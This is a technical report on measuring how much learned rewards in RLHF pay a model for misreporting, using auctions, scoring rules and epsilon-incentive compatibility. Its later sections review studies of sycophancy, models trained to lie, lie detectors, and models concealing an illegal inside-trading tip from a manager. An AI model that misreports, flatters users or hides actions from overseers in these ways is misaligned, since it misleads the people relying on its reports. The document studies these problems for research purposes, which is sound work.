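# Approximate incentive compatibility: measuring how much a learned reward pays for misreporting

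## Truthful reporting and learned rewards

Approximate incentive compatibility measures how far a reward system falls short of making truthful reporting the best choice. The idea comes from mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. In an auction, the standard example, a seller wants to know what each bidder thinks a painting is worth, but only the bidders know, and they will name whatever figure gets them the best deal. The same problem arises when a weather service grades its forecasters. It now also arises in training language models, where a scoring program rewards answers without direct access to the information behind them.

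In economics, an agent's private information, or type, is what only that agent knows. The agent sends a report about its type, which may be a bid, a probability or a statement in words. A mechanism is a rule that turns reports into an outcome, such as who gets a painting and at what price. A misreport is a report that differs from what the agent believes. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, call a mechanism incentive compatible if no agent can do better by misreporting. This definition allows a misreport to do as well as the truth.

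### Two auctions

In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid and the highest bid wins. Under first-price rules, the winner pays the amount they bid. In 1961 William Vickrey, an economist at Columbia University, proposed that the winner pay only the second-highest bid. Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* compares the two rules for a bidder who values a concert ticket at $100.

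In a second-price auction, a bidder who values the item at $100 pays m, the highest bid anyone else makes, if she wins. Her own bid determines only whether she wins. Winning is worth 100 − m to her, which is a profit when m is below $100 and a loss when m is above it, so an honest bid of $100 wins exactly when winning is profitable. A bid of $500 changes the result only when m is between $100 and $500, and then she overpays. A bid of $60 changes the result only when m is between $60 and $100, and then she misses a profitable purchase. This holds however the others choose their bids, so she doesn't need to predict what they will do.

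Under first-price rules, an honest bid earns her nothing, because she either loses or pays the full $100 that the ticket is worth to her. She can profit only by bidding below her value, which auction theorists call shading. Scientific American notes that if she knew the next-highest bid was $70, she could bid $70.01 and come out $29.99 ahead. Usually she does not know the other bids, so suppose she faces one rival whose bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. A bid of b dollars then wins with probability b/100 and earns her 100 − b if it wins, for an expected profit of b(100 − b)/100. This is largest at b = 50, where it is $25. Both the best misreport and the amount it earns depend on her beliefs about the rival.

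Many mechanisms in use are not incentive compatible. Balcan and colleagues observe that most real-world auctions use first-price rules and that the US Treasury has sold bills through a variant of them since 1929. Their reasons include that the rules are often easier to explain and that incentive-compatible alternatives can leak sensitive information about the bidders. Even the second-price auction stops being incentive compatible once bidders must spend money or computation to find out what the item is worth to them. Economists therefore also use a looser standard, epsilon-incentive compatibility, under which an agent may gain from misreporting, but by at most epsilon.

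### Paying for a probability

A forecaster's private information is a belief, for example that there is a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau warned in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that a forecaster who is graded may end up "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to analyse the weather.

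It is easy to write a scoring rule that rewards misreporting. One example scores a forecaster by the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she believes the chance of rain is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives her an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while reporting that rain is certain gives her 0.70. Exaggerating therefore raises her expected score by 0.12, and it helps for any belief other than 0, 0.5 or 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) show in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that the corresponding rule for continuous quantities such as temperature has the same fault, "despite its intuitive appeal".

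Brier's remedy was to square the error. Let x be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not, and let q be the reported probability. In the form used here, the Brier score is 1 minus the squared error:

S(q, x) = 1 − (q − x)²

For a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is p, the expected score is

E[S] = p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²]
  = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term contains the report. It is zero when q = p and otherwise lowers the expected score by the square of q's distance from p, so reporting the true belief maximises the expected score. The forecaster at 70 percent now expects a score of 0.79 for reporting honestly and 0.70 for claiming certainty.

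The original version was reversed, with 0 for perfect forecasts and 2 for the worst possible ones. Brier illustrated it with ten occasions on which rain fell three times. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart and gave a 30 percent chance of rain each time would have scored 0.42. By the same formula, forecasting "no rain" with certainty every time would have scored 0.60, which is worse, despite being right on seven of the ten occasions.

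A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. In auction terms, a proper scoring rule is an incentive-compatible mechanism with a single agent. Meteorologists often rescale a forecaster's average score against a reference forecast's, and Gneiting and Raftery point out that the rescaled scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. They also cite Allan Murphy's 1973 result that, for the rescaled Brier score, the benefit of hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. An improper rule can therefore leave forecasters very little to gain by misreporting.

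Researchers have recently begun using scoring rules to train language models. A common way to train a model on mathematics or factual questions is to give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this encourages confident guessing. A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right earns 0.2 on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. The model's stated confidence has no effect on the reward. The reward is therefore incentive compatible for confidence reports, but only because every report earns the same, so the model has no incentive to prefer the truthful one.

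Their alternative asks the model for an answer and a confidence q, and subtracts the squared error of q from the reward for correctness. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with each reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.37 with the reward for correctness alone and 0.03 with the new one, while accuracy was nearly the same (63.0 and 62.1 percent).

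### Learning a reward from comparisons

That method needs an answer key. Most requests to a language model, such as those for advice, a summary or an explanation, don't have one, so developers train a second model to score the responses. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

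The preferences usually come in pairs. A labeller sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the usual construction of the reward model: developers take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and put in its place a component that produces a single number. That number is the reward r(y) for an answer y. To connect rewards with choices, most developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

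Probability that a labeller prefers y to y′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

The formula predicts that labellers will split evenly between two answers with equal rewards. An answer whose reward is one unit higher than the other's should win about 73 percent of comparisons, and one whose reward is two units higher should win about 88 percent. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. The predictions depend only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every answer's reward would not change them. A single reward therefore means little by itself, but the gap between the rewards of a truthful answer and a misreport predicts which of them labellers would choose.

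This procedure does not refer to what the language model believes, and truth affects the reward only so far as labellers recognise and prefer it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised case with unlimited comparisons and a perfectly flexible reward model. In that case, the fitted reward ranks answers by how often a randomly chosen labeller would prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking measures broad acceptability, which will often agree with accuracy but can differ from it wherever a false answer reads better than a true one.

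In the last step, the language model is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that highly scored answers become more probable. A penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point limits this adjustment, because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", and a policy trained to maximize it without restraint ends up producing answers that score well but serve people badly. Halpern and colleagues add that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap in reward between two answers can shift a lot of probability from one to the other.

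### The policy as the reporting agent

These pieces fit the vocabulary of mechanism design as follows.

| | Second-price auction | Weather forecast | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting agent | Bidder | Forecaster | Policy |
| Private information | What the ticket is worth to the bidder | Believed chance of rain | What the policy knows about the question |
| Report | Bid | Stated probability | Answer |
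| Mechanism | Rule for choosing winner and price | Scoring rule | Reward model |
| Payoff | Value of the ticket minus the price | Score | Reward |

Words like "knows" and "believes" need care in the last column. If a misreport scores higher than the truthful answer and training samples both, training tends to make the misreport more frequent, whether or not the policy weighs its options as a bidder does or has anything resembling a motive. Damani and colleagues note that an answer's correctness is settled once a model has written it, but that a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain about it. A truthful report of belief would convey this kind of uncertainty.

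Reward models also differ from scoring rules in the information they use. A scoring rule compares the forecast with the weather, so forecasters with different beliefs expect different scores for the same report, and one rule can make honesty best for all of them. A typical reward model uses only the prompt and the answer, so it gives each answer to a question one fixed score. If two policies face the same yes-or-no question, one with evidence for "yes" and the other with evidence for "no", the policy whose evidence supports the lower-scoring answer gains by misreporting. Honesty is optimal for both only if the two answers score the same, but training with a reward model that scored every possible honest answer alike would not help a policy learn which answer is right.

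Such a reward therefore can't be expected to be exactly incentive compatible for every conceivable belief. It is more likely to be so for the beliefs that a particular policy actually holds. When the reward model favours the answer that the policy has reason to believe, a truthful report can earn the highest reward. This incentive can fail when the policy has information that the reward model does not reflect, which is also when its report would be most valuable.

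Human labellers can also misreport to steer what a model learns. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that groups whose preferences jointly shape a model can usually gain by misreporting them. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan look for rules that would lead annotators to give honest and careful comparisons. This report examines a different case, in which the reward model is already in place and the agent that might misreport is the policy in training.

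A first-price auction rewards shading, which means bidding less than the item is worth to you, and an auctioneer can ask how many dollars a bidder gains from the best shaded bid. Similarly, if a learned reward is not exactly incentive compatible, we can ask how far it falls short and whether that can be measured.

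## What epsilon-incentive compatibility measures

The gain from misreporting is the expected reward of a misreport minus the expected reward of the truthful report, for the same agent with the same beliefs. Let t stand for what the agent privately knows, s for its report, and z for anything else that affects the payoff u, such as the weather or the other bids. Then

Gain(t, s) = E[u(t, s, z)] − E[u(t, t, z)]

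where E is an average over z, given what the agent knows. A reward is epsilon-incentive compatible if no t and s give a gain above epsilon. A reward that meets this standard at 0.1 also meets it at 0.2, so the figure of interest is the smallest epsilon that works, which is the largest gain. The truthful report has a gain of zero by definition, so epsilon is never negative, and an epsilon of zero is exact incentive compatibility.

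### The linear score

The faulty scoring rule described earlier, which pays a forecaster the probability she gave to whatever happened, makes a convenient example. With x equal to 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, that rule is the linear score, 1 − |q − x|. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is p and reports q expects

E[S] = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)
  = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q

This is a straight line in q. When p is above 1/2 the line slopes upward, so her best report is 1, which earns p on average. The truth earns p² + (1 − p)². The gain is therefore

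p − p² − (1 − p)² = (2p − 1)(1 − p)

The first factor is the slope, or how much her expected score rises per unit of exaggeration. The second is the room she has left to exaggerate. Their product is zero at p = 0.5, where the slope is zero, and at p = 1, where she has no room. It peaks at p = 0.75, where an honest report has an expected score of 0.625 and a report of 1 has an expected score of 0.75, a gain of 0.125. Beliefs below 1/2 are symmetric, with a best report of 0 and a second peak at p = 0.25. Epsilon for the linear score is therefore 0.125. If her beliefs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, her average gain is 1/12, or about 0.083.

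The literature on scoring rules has its own name for this standard. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, design ways to score students' reviews of one another's homework. In their numerical setting, a reviewer holds beliefs about several qualities of a piece of work, such as whether a proof is correct and how clear it is, and reports the mean of her belief about each. They call a scoring rule epsilon-approximately proper if, for every belief and every alternative report,

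E[score of the true means] ≥ E[score of the alternative] − epsilon

where the reviewer's own belief determines the averages. The Brier score satisfies this with epsilon at 0, and the linear score with epsilon at 0.125 and nothing smaller.

### Ex post, ex interim, ex ante

Economists use several versions of epsilon, and the same rule can look perfect under one and poor under another. The versions differ in which quantities they average over and which they maximise over. The table applies four versions to three rules. For the two scores, beliefs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and it rains as often as the beliefs imply. For the auction, the bidder and her one rival each have a value equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100, and the rival bids honestly.

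| Version | Calculation | Brier score | Linear score | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post | Largest gain over all t, s and z | 1 | 1 | $100 |
| Ex interim | Average over z, then largest over t and s | 0 | 0.125 | $25 |
| Ex ante | Average over z, largest over s, then average over t | 0 | 0.083 | $8.33 |
| Expected regret | Largest over s, then average over z and t | 0.167 | 0.333 | $16.67 |

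The ex post version and expected regret both let the agent choose its misreport after seeing z, so even the Brier score fails them. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and says so scores 0.91 if it rains and 0.51 if it stays dry. If she had known the weather, she would have reported 1 or 0 and scored 1. Her regret is therefore 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, which averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Any rule that gives its top score only to a perfect forecast fails for the same reason. The 0.21 is the value of information she lacked when she reported, so it gave her no reason to lie.

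In the ex interim version, the agent knows only her own belief when she chooses what to report, so this version is the natural one for reports of belief. Balcan and colleagues estimate it for auctions, averaging over the other bidders' types and requiring the bound to hold for every type the agent could have. They leave out the ex post version, which is a worst case that samples cannot reveal. They contrast their measure with the expected regret that Dütting and colleagues bound for auctions run by neural networks. A reader who compared the Brier score's expected regret (0.167) with the linear score's average gain (0.083) would wrongly conclude that the Brier score encourages more misreporting.

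Lubin and Parkes (2012), in their survey of these measures, *Approximate Strategyproofness*, note that interim regret never exceeds ex post regret, since an agent who sees the other reports can do anything that a less informed agent can. They add that ex post regret matters in some settings because participants who later discover that they would have gained by lying may consider the mechanism unfair.

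For a single policy facing a learned reward, t is the policy's information about a prompt and s is its answer. The meaning of z depends on the reward. If the reward compares a stated confidence with an answer key, z is whether the answer was right, and the distinction between ex post and ex interim matters as much as it does in weather forecasting. If a randomly chosen person scores each answer, z includes that person's identity, and a policy with this information could flatter that person's opinions. If a reward model gives each answer to a prompt one fixed score, there is no z to average over. Ex post and ex interim are then the same, as are expected regret and ex ante, and the only remaining choice is between the worst case over t and the average over t.

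The worst case over every conceivable t is too strict for such a model, because the model cannot reward honesty more than misreporting for opposite beliefs at once. If "yes" gets a reward of 3 and "no" gets 1, epsilon is at least 2, even if "yes" is correct and no actual policy has evidence against it. To be useful, a value of epsilon has to be reported with the beliefs it covers, such as those a particular policy holds on a particular set of prompts.

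Averaging over those prompts has the opposite weakness. In *Interacting Principal-Agent Games*, Roberson (2026) uses an ex ante bound for organisations that each design incentives for their own members. He notes that a limit on every type's gain implies the same limit on the average, but a limit on the average lets some types gain more than that limit. A reward that gives 5 extra points for a lie on one prompt in a thousand, and none for lying on the rest, has an ex ante epsilon of only 0.005. When epsilon is exactly zero, the two bounds are equivalent except for types that never occur, because the best gains are never negative and so can average zero only if each is zero.

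Percentiles offer a compromise. Lubin and Parkes describe a measure that reports a percentile of ex post regret, such as the 95th, which an agent's regret stays below 95 percent of the time. The same measure could apply to gains across prompts, although the 95th percentile would still miss a lie that benefits the liar on only one prompt in a thousand.

### Frequency, distance and harm

Epsilon limits how much a misreport can gain, which is different from how often a profitable misreport exists. Under the linear score, a profitable misreport exists for every belief except 0, 0.5 and 1. The same is true of a mix that gives the Brier score a weight of 99 percent and the linear score 1 percent, but no misreport under the mix gains more than 0.00003. Counting the beliefs that have a profitable misreport would therefore make the two rules look equally bad. Lubin and Parkes think such counts are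 probably too crude to guide design, but say they help explain why some real mechanisms, including those for assigning pupils to schools, look the way they do.

Nor does epsilon measure how far the best misreport lies from the truth. Three beliefs under the linear score show how loosely the two are connected:

| Belief | Best report | Distance from the truth | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.010 |
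| 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

The forecaster who is almost undecided tells the biggest lie and gains the least. Distance needs a condition of its own, and Fiat, Karlin and colleagues (2018), in *Approaching Utopia*, supply one. They wanted auctions that would hold up against spiteful bidders, who will give up a little money to make a rival pay more. Their solution was to make lying cost more the further it strays. They call a mechanism c-strongly truthful if an agent with true value v who reports v′ instead loses at least

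½ c (v′ − v)²

The Brier score meets this condition with c = 2, since reporting q instead of p reduces the expected reward by exactly (q − p)². Fiat and colleagues show that, for a single buyer whose value lies in a known range, the strongest mechanism of this kind is the quadratic scoring rule in another form.

If a reward is strongly truthful, a limit on how much expected reward a forecaster loses by misreporting also limits how far her report can be from her belief. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who loses at most 0.01 in expected score must report within 0.1 of her true belief, because 0.1² = 0.01. That is still a fairly wide margin for such a small loss. A reward that ignores the report has an epsilon of zero, as the Brier score does, but gives no such guarantee. For example, a reward for correctness alone ignores stated confidence.

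Lubin and Parkes also list the marginal incentive, the rate at which an agent's payoff rises as its report starts to move away from the truth. For the linear score this rate is |2p − 1|, so it is 0.9 at a belief of 0.95, where the total gain is small, and only 0.5 at 0.75, where the gain is largest. They recommend marginal measures for agents who adjust their reports gradually in response to feedback. A policy in training changes more like this than like an agent who calculates the best lie and switches to it at once.

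Epsilon measures what the agent gains from a misreport, not the harm, which falls mostly on whoever relies on the report. In the table above, a forecaster who thinks rain is nearly a coin toss gains only 0.010 by calling it certain, but badly misleads anyone who believes the report. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 0.95 gains more than four times as much from the same report and hardly misleads anyone. The gap between gain and harm can be wider with a language model. A reward model might give the same half a point for a wrong date in a history answer as for a wrong dose in a medical one. Ranking misreports by harm would require a separate measure of what each does to the user.

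### The units of epsilon

Epsilon has the same units as the reward, which in an auction are dollars. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, epsilon also grows tenfold, although the agent's preferences among reports stay the same. Adding a constant to every reward leaves epsilon unchanged.

Economists usually deal with this by fixing the range in advance. Lu and colleagues keep their scores between 0 and 1. Balcan and colleagues assume payoffs between −1 and 1, and note that a range of −H to H would make the error of their estimates H times as large. On a score from 0 to 1, an epsilon of 0.125 is an eighth of the full range.

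Learned rewards have no fixed range. Suppose one reward model's scores for typical answers span 2 points and the best lie gains 0.5, while another's span 40 points and the best lie gains 5. The second model's epsilon is ten times larger, but it is only an eighth of the model's range, while the first model's is a quarter. Dividing by the range makes the comparison fairer, but a neural network's scores have no built-in maximum or minimum, so the range has to be estimated from a sample of answers and will grow if someone finds an answer that scores outside it. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards is less sensitive to outliers, but the result depends on which policy wrote the answers. The same reward model would look worse if the policy's answers were all alike.

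The Bradley-Terry formula provides a third scale for reward models fitted to comparisons. It converts a gain of 0.1 into a predicted 52.5 percent chance that a labeller would choose the misreport over the truthful answer, and a gain of 0.5 into a 62 percent chance. These percentages mean the same thing across reward models, provided nobody has rescaled the rewards after fitting and the predictions match labellers' actual choices. They don't directly measure how strongly training would respond, which also depends on the training settings.

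### The case for tolerating a small epsilon

Lubin and Parkes observe that a mechanism fails exact incentive compatibility if one agent can gain even a small benefit by misreporting on one occasion. Economists have proved that this standard rules out many otherwise desirable mechanisms, most famously in voting. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that with three or more possible outcomes, a deterministic voting rule under which nobody ever gains by misstating their preferences must be a dictatorship, in which one voter decides everything.

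Birrell and Pass argue in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting* that this result gives too much weight to tiny gains. People often don't bother to lie for a very small gain, because lying is uncomfortable and working out a successful lie takes effort. They therefore allow each voter to gain up to epsilon by lying, where any outcome is worth between 0 and 1 to a voter. Relaxing the standard does not help deterministic rules, so they add a little randomness. For each candidate, they count how many votes would have to change for that candidate to win. The ordinary winner has a count of zero. They then draw the winner at random, with each candidate's chance falling linearly as their count rises and reaching zero at a cut-off. One voter can change each count by at most one, and so has little influence on the draw.

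In an election with 100 million voters and three candidates, an epsilon of 0.001 is enough to ensure that any candidate who wins by at least 12,500 votes still wins. Birrell and Pass also find that epsilon has to shrink more slowly than 1/n as the number of voters, n, grows. If it shrinks faster, the only rules that qualify are lotteries over trivial rules, which either depend on a single voter or allow at most two outcomes.

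Another argument comes from large markets. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) proposes a standard under which truthful reporting must be within epsilon of optimal once the market is large enough. Uniform-price auctions, a common way to sell many identical items such as treasury bills, meet this standard. Every winner pays the same market price, and one bidder in a large market can hardly move that price, so she gains almost nothing by shading, or bidding below her true value. Pay-as-bid auctions, which are also common, fail the standard because each winner pays her own bid, so shading saves her money however many others take part. The argument does not carry over easily to a policy and its reward model, because the policy's answer determines the whole reward, much as a winner's bid determines her price in a pay-as-bid auction.

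Lubin and Parkes give the general form of the argument from effort. Let C be an agent's cost of misreporting, which may come from gathering information, doing computation or going against its conscience. If epsilon is no greater than C, misreporting brings no net gain, and the mechanism is "approximately strategyproof with respect to cost C". This justifies the tolerance only if the estimate of C is accurate. A policy in training has no conscience, and whether it responds to small gains depends on the training algorithm.

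Allowing a small epsilon can also ensure that an equilibrium exists when organisations affect one another. In Roberson's model, a slight change in one organisation's rules can give another's members a reason to lie. Roger Myerson showed in 1982 that a game of this kind may have no equilibrium if every organisation's rules must be exactly incentive compatible. Roberson proves that, under broad conditions, an equilibrium exists for any epsilon above zero.

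All of these arguments concern the agent. In *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, Balseiro, Besbes and Castro (2021) turn to the designer, studying one seller with one item and one buyer whose value for it is private. If the buyer always picks his best option, the seller can do no better than post a fixed price. They calculate how much more the seller can earn if the buyer will settle for any option within epsilon of his best.

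The extra revenue is roughly proportional to epsilon for deterministic mechanisms, but a seller who can randomise does much better. When revenue falls off smoothly on either side of the best price, as it does for many common distributions of buyers' values, the extra revenue is of order epsilon^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. It therefore becomes larger relative to epsilon as epsilon shrinks. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it is ten times epsilon when epsilon is 0.001 and a hundred times epsilon when epsilon is 0.000001.

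The exponent depends on the shape of the revenue curve. If revenue falls roughly in proportion to the distance from its peak raised to the power α, the extra revenue is of order epsilon^(α/(2α−1)). This is close to epsilon when the peak is sharp and close to epsilon^(1/2), the upper limit economists already knew, when the curve is very flat.

The gains can exceed epsilon because incentive compatibility imposes a constraint for each pair of a true value and a possible report. A buyer with a high value must not want to imitate one with a slightly lower value, who must not want to imitate the next one down, and so on. Relaxing every constraint by epsilon adds slack at each link in this chain, and the slack accumulates. Balseiro and colleagues show this with links of equal length δ. The chain then has about 1/δ links, which together contribute about epsilon/δ, and the length of the links adds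 about 2δ. Shorter links raise the first term and lower the second. The sum is smallest when δ is near the square root of epsilon, which gives the older limit. Varying the length of the links to suit the revenue curve gives the sharper limit.

The change favours the designer in this model because Balseiro and colleagues assume that a buyer with several nearly equal options picks the one the seller likes best. A designer who relies on a learned reward can't assume that a policy will produce the answer they like best when several are nearly equal.

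## What counts as a misreport in free text

A bidder who values a ticket at $100 has exactly one truthful bid. A policy that knows why the sky is blue has countless truthful answers, and a reward model may score them very differently. Defining a gain from misreporting for text therefore means choosing which truthful answer to compare the lie with. For a given prompt,

Gain = r(best dishonest answer) − r(truthful baseline)

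where r is the reward and the truthful baseline is the chosen honest answer.

### The truthful baseline

Suppose a reward model gives 0.2 to a plain honest answer, 0.9 to a polished honest answer and 1.0 to a polished lie. The gain is 0.8 against the plain answer and 0.1 against the polished one. The larger figure has two parts:

1.0 − 0.2 = (1.0 − 0.9) + (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.1 + 0.7

The 0.7 is payment for style, which a policy can collect without writing anything it believes to be false. Only the 0.1 rewards dishonesty.

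The highest-scoring honest answer is the closest counterpart to the truthful bid, because an agent determined to be honest will still pick the honest answer that scores highest. If the search misses that answer, the gain from misreporting looks larger than it is. Using a plain honest answer as the baseline shows how much a policy that now writes such answers could raise its score by switching to polished lies. That can matter in training, which works on the answers a policy actually produces, but most of the increase may come from the polish rather than the lying.

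The choice makes a large difference in real data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. They tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot from 2023, on 266 common misconceptions. An answer that persuasively agreed with the user's mistake outscored a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually lost to a correction that also explained why the user was wrong, winning only 45 percent of the time even on the hardest misconceptions. These win rates don't show how large the differences in reward were. Sharma and colleagues also chose each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, and a similar search for honest answers might lower the 45 percent figure.

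Matched pairs separate content from style more systematically. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, takes a correct and an incorrect answer to the same prompt and presents each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons. In three of them the styles match, so the answers differ only in substance. The incorrect answer is more elaborate in three hard pairs, and the correct answer is more elaborate in three easy pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a reward model that relies on length or formatting does well on the easy pairs and poorly on the hard ones.

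The benchmark reports how often the correct answer wins, but one could also calculate gains from the same scores. Pairs with matching styles would correspond to the 0.1 in the example above, and hard pairs to the 0.8.

Matching the style of the honest answer and the lie works less well when style carries meaning. If a policy is 60 percent sure of a claim, "probably" is part of its honest report. Deleting it to make the honest answer sound as confident as the lie would turn that answer into a misreport.

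### Honest mistakes and belief checks

RM-Bench sorts answers by whether they are correct, whereas a misreport depends on what the policy believes. Suppose a policy believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Answering "Sydney" would be an honest mistake, and answering "Canberra" would be a misreport even though it is correct. A reward model that scored "Canberra" higher would then show a gain from misreporting while doing what its designers wanted. Evaluators can avoid both cases by using only questions where the policy's belief is correct, so that every wrong answer is a misreport.

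In the Claude 2 experiment, Sharma and colleagues ranked the difficulty of misconceptions by the probability that Claude 2 itself gave to each one being true. The 45 percent figure is for the hardest misconceptions, where Claude 2 was most inclined to share the user's mistake. A policy with the same beliefs might give some of the agreeing answers sincerely.

Agreement with a user is a poor sign of dishonesty because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three sets of human preference data with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

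To find out what a model believes, researchers usually ask it under conditions that give it no reason to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) kept only the trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. For each question, they then collected one answer after a prompt that encouraged honesty and one after a prompt that encouraged lying. An evaluator could score both answers with a reward model to measure the gain from misreporting, and would have some evidence of what the answering model believed.

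Cooney and colleagues note, however, that some prompts, such as those that ask for role-play, may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief. A neutral prompt also reveals beliefs only if the model is honest by default. If earlier training had taught the model to repeat a popular falsehood, the check would record that falsehood as the model's belief.

Models that researchers have trained to lie raise the same doubt. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to repeat the phrase without believing it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 models of their own, which stated a belief in their written reasoning and denied it in their final answer. One reasoned that the user was female, used feminine grammar when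 translating her sentence into French, and then denied knowing her gender.

Existing lie detectors could not reliably supply this information. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, three detectors that read a model's internal activity or output probabilities scored 0.81 to 0.85 when the model was prompted to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the 13 trained models. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose beliefs were visible there. Some circularity is hard to avoid when testing lie detectors, because proving that a model believes something other than what it says is a form of lie detection.

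Another weakness of asking afterwards is that the answer doesn't prove the model held the same view earlier. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told two open-weight models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, the models spread their answers across all ten, because no choice had existed before the question. When the prompt had named a secret choice, they gave it about 99.9 percent of their answer probability, so a follow-up question can retrieve information that was already there.

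A single sampled answer can also mislead, because models generate text partly at random. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, on questions about an equipment log, roughly one sampled answer in five was false in the cases where the sampling settings allowed a false answer. The models often produced these false answers even though they gave the true one a higher probability. Belief checks are safer if they use the probabilities or many samples instead of one reply.

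### Omission and misleading emphasis

A policy can mislead without writing a false sentence. When asked about a drug's risks, it might list four mild side effects and leave out liver damage, or mention liver damage in a clause at the end. Checking each sentence against the policy's beliefs would not catch either answer. But omission alone can't make an answer dishonest, because every answer leaves something out.

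One possible standard is to judge an answer by what readers conclude from it. If the policy's estimate of the chance of serious liver damage is 10 percent and readers conclude it is 1 percent, the answer misreports that estimate even if each sentence is true. The truthful baseline is the highest-scoring answer that leads readers to conclude 10 percent. This standard covers omission and emphasis, but the result depends on who the readers are, and someone has to measure what they conclude.

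An easier method is to list in advance the points a full answer should cover and check for each one. This would catch a missing side effect but not a buried one, because the answer still mentions it.

### False answers and the benefit of deceiving

Deception may not be the cause when a model prefers an answer it has good reason to think false. For example, the model might tend to say "no", and so give a false answer whenever the truth is "yes". Shkolnikov uses the term "utility misattribution" for treating a preference for false information as deceit without showing that the benefit of misleading someone contributes to that preference.

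Shkolnikov illustrates the difference with a trading system that receives an illegal inside tip. Denying a trade it made on the tip would protect its gains, while admitting to a trade it never made would protect nothing. Both reports are false, so a model that generally leans towards falsehood would favour both. If a model favours only the profitable denial, that is evidence that the advantage affects its reports.

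Shkolnikov varied whether the manager asking about the tip already knew of it, while keeping the payoff the same. When the manager did not know, the preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma 4 26B and 13 points higher in Qwen 3.6 27B. Whether the answer could mislead anyone therefore affected what the models preferred, but the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively framed questions, and only 8 and 1 for negatively framed ones.

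Shkolnikov also varied whether the models kept or lost the trading gains through concealment. The models did not reliably pass checks that they understood this change, so the experiment could not show that they responded to the payoff. Telling the models to maximise returns increased concealment even when concealment would lose money, which suggests that the instruction did more than make them pursue profit.

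Epsilon does not depend on a policy's motives, but they matter when an evaluator sees a trained policy give false answers and blames the reward. Shkolnikov's comparison suggests testing whether the policy gives more false answers where they raise its reward than where they don't.

### Turning text into numbers

Another approach is to convert the text into reports that have a well-defined truthful value. *Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) does this for students' peer reviews of homework, using the instructor's reviews as the truth. A language model first summarises the instructor's reviews of an assignment into a list of points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. It then records whether each student's review agrees with each point, disagrees with it or doesn't mention it. A proper scoring rule scores these entries against the instructor's.

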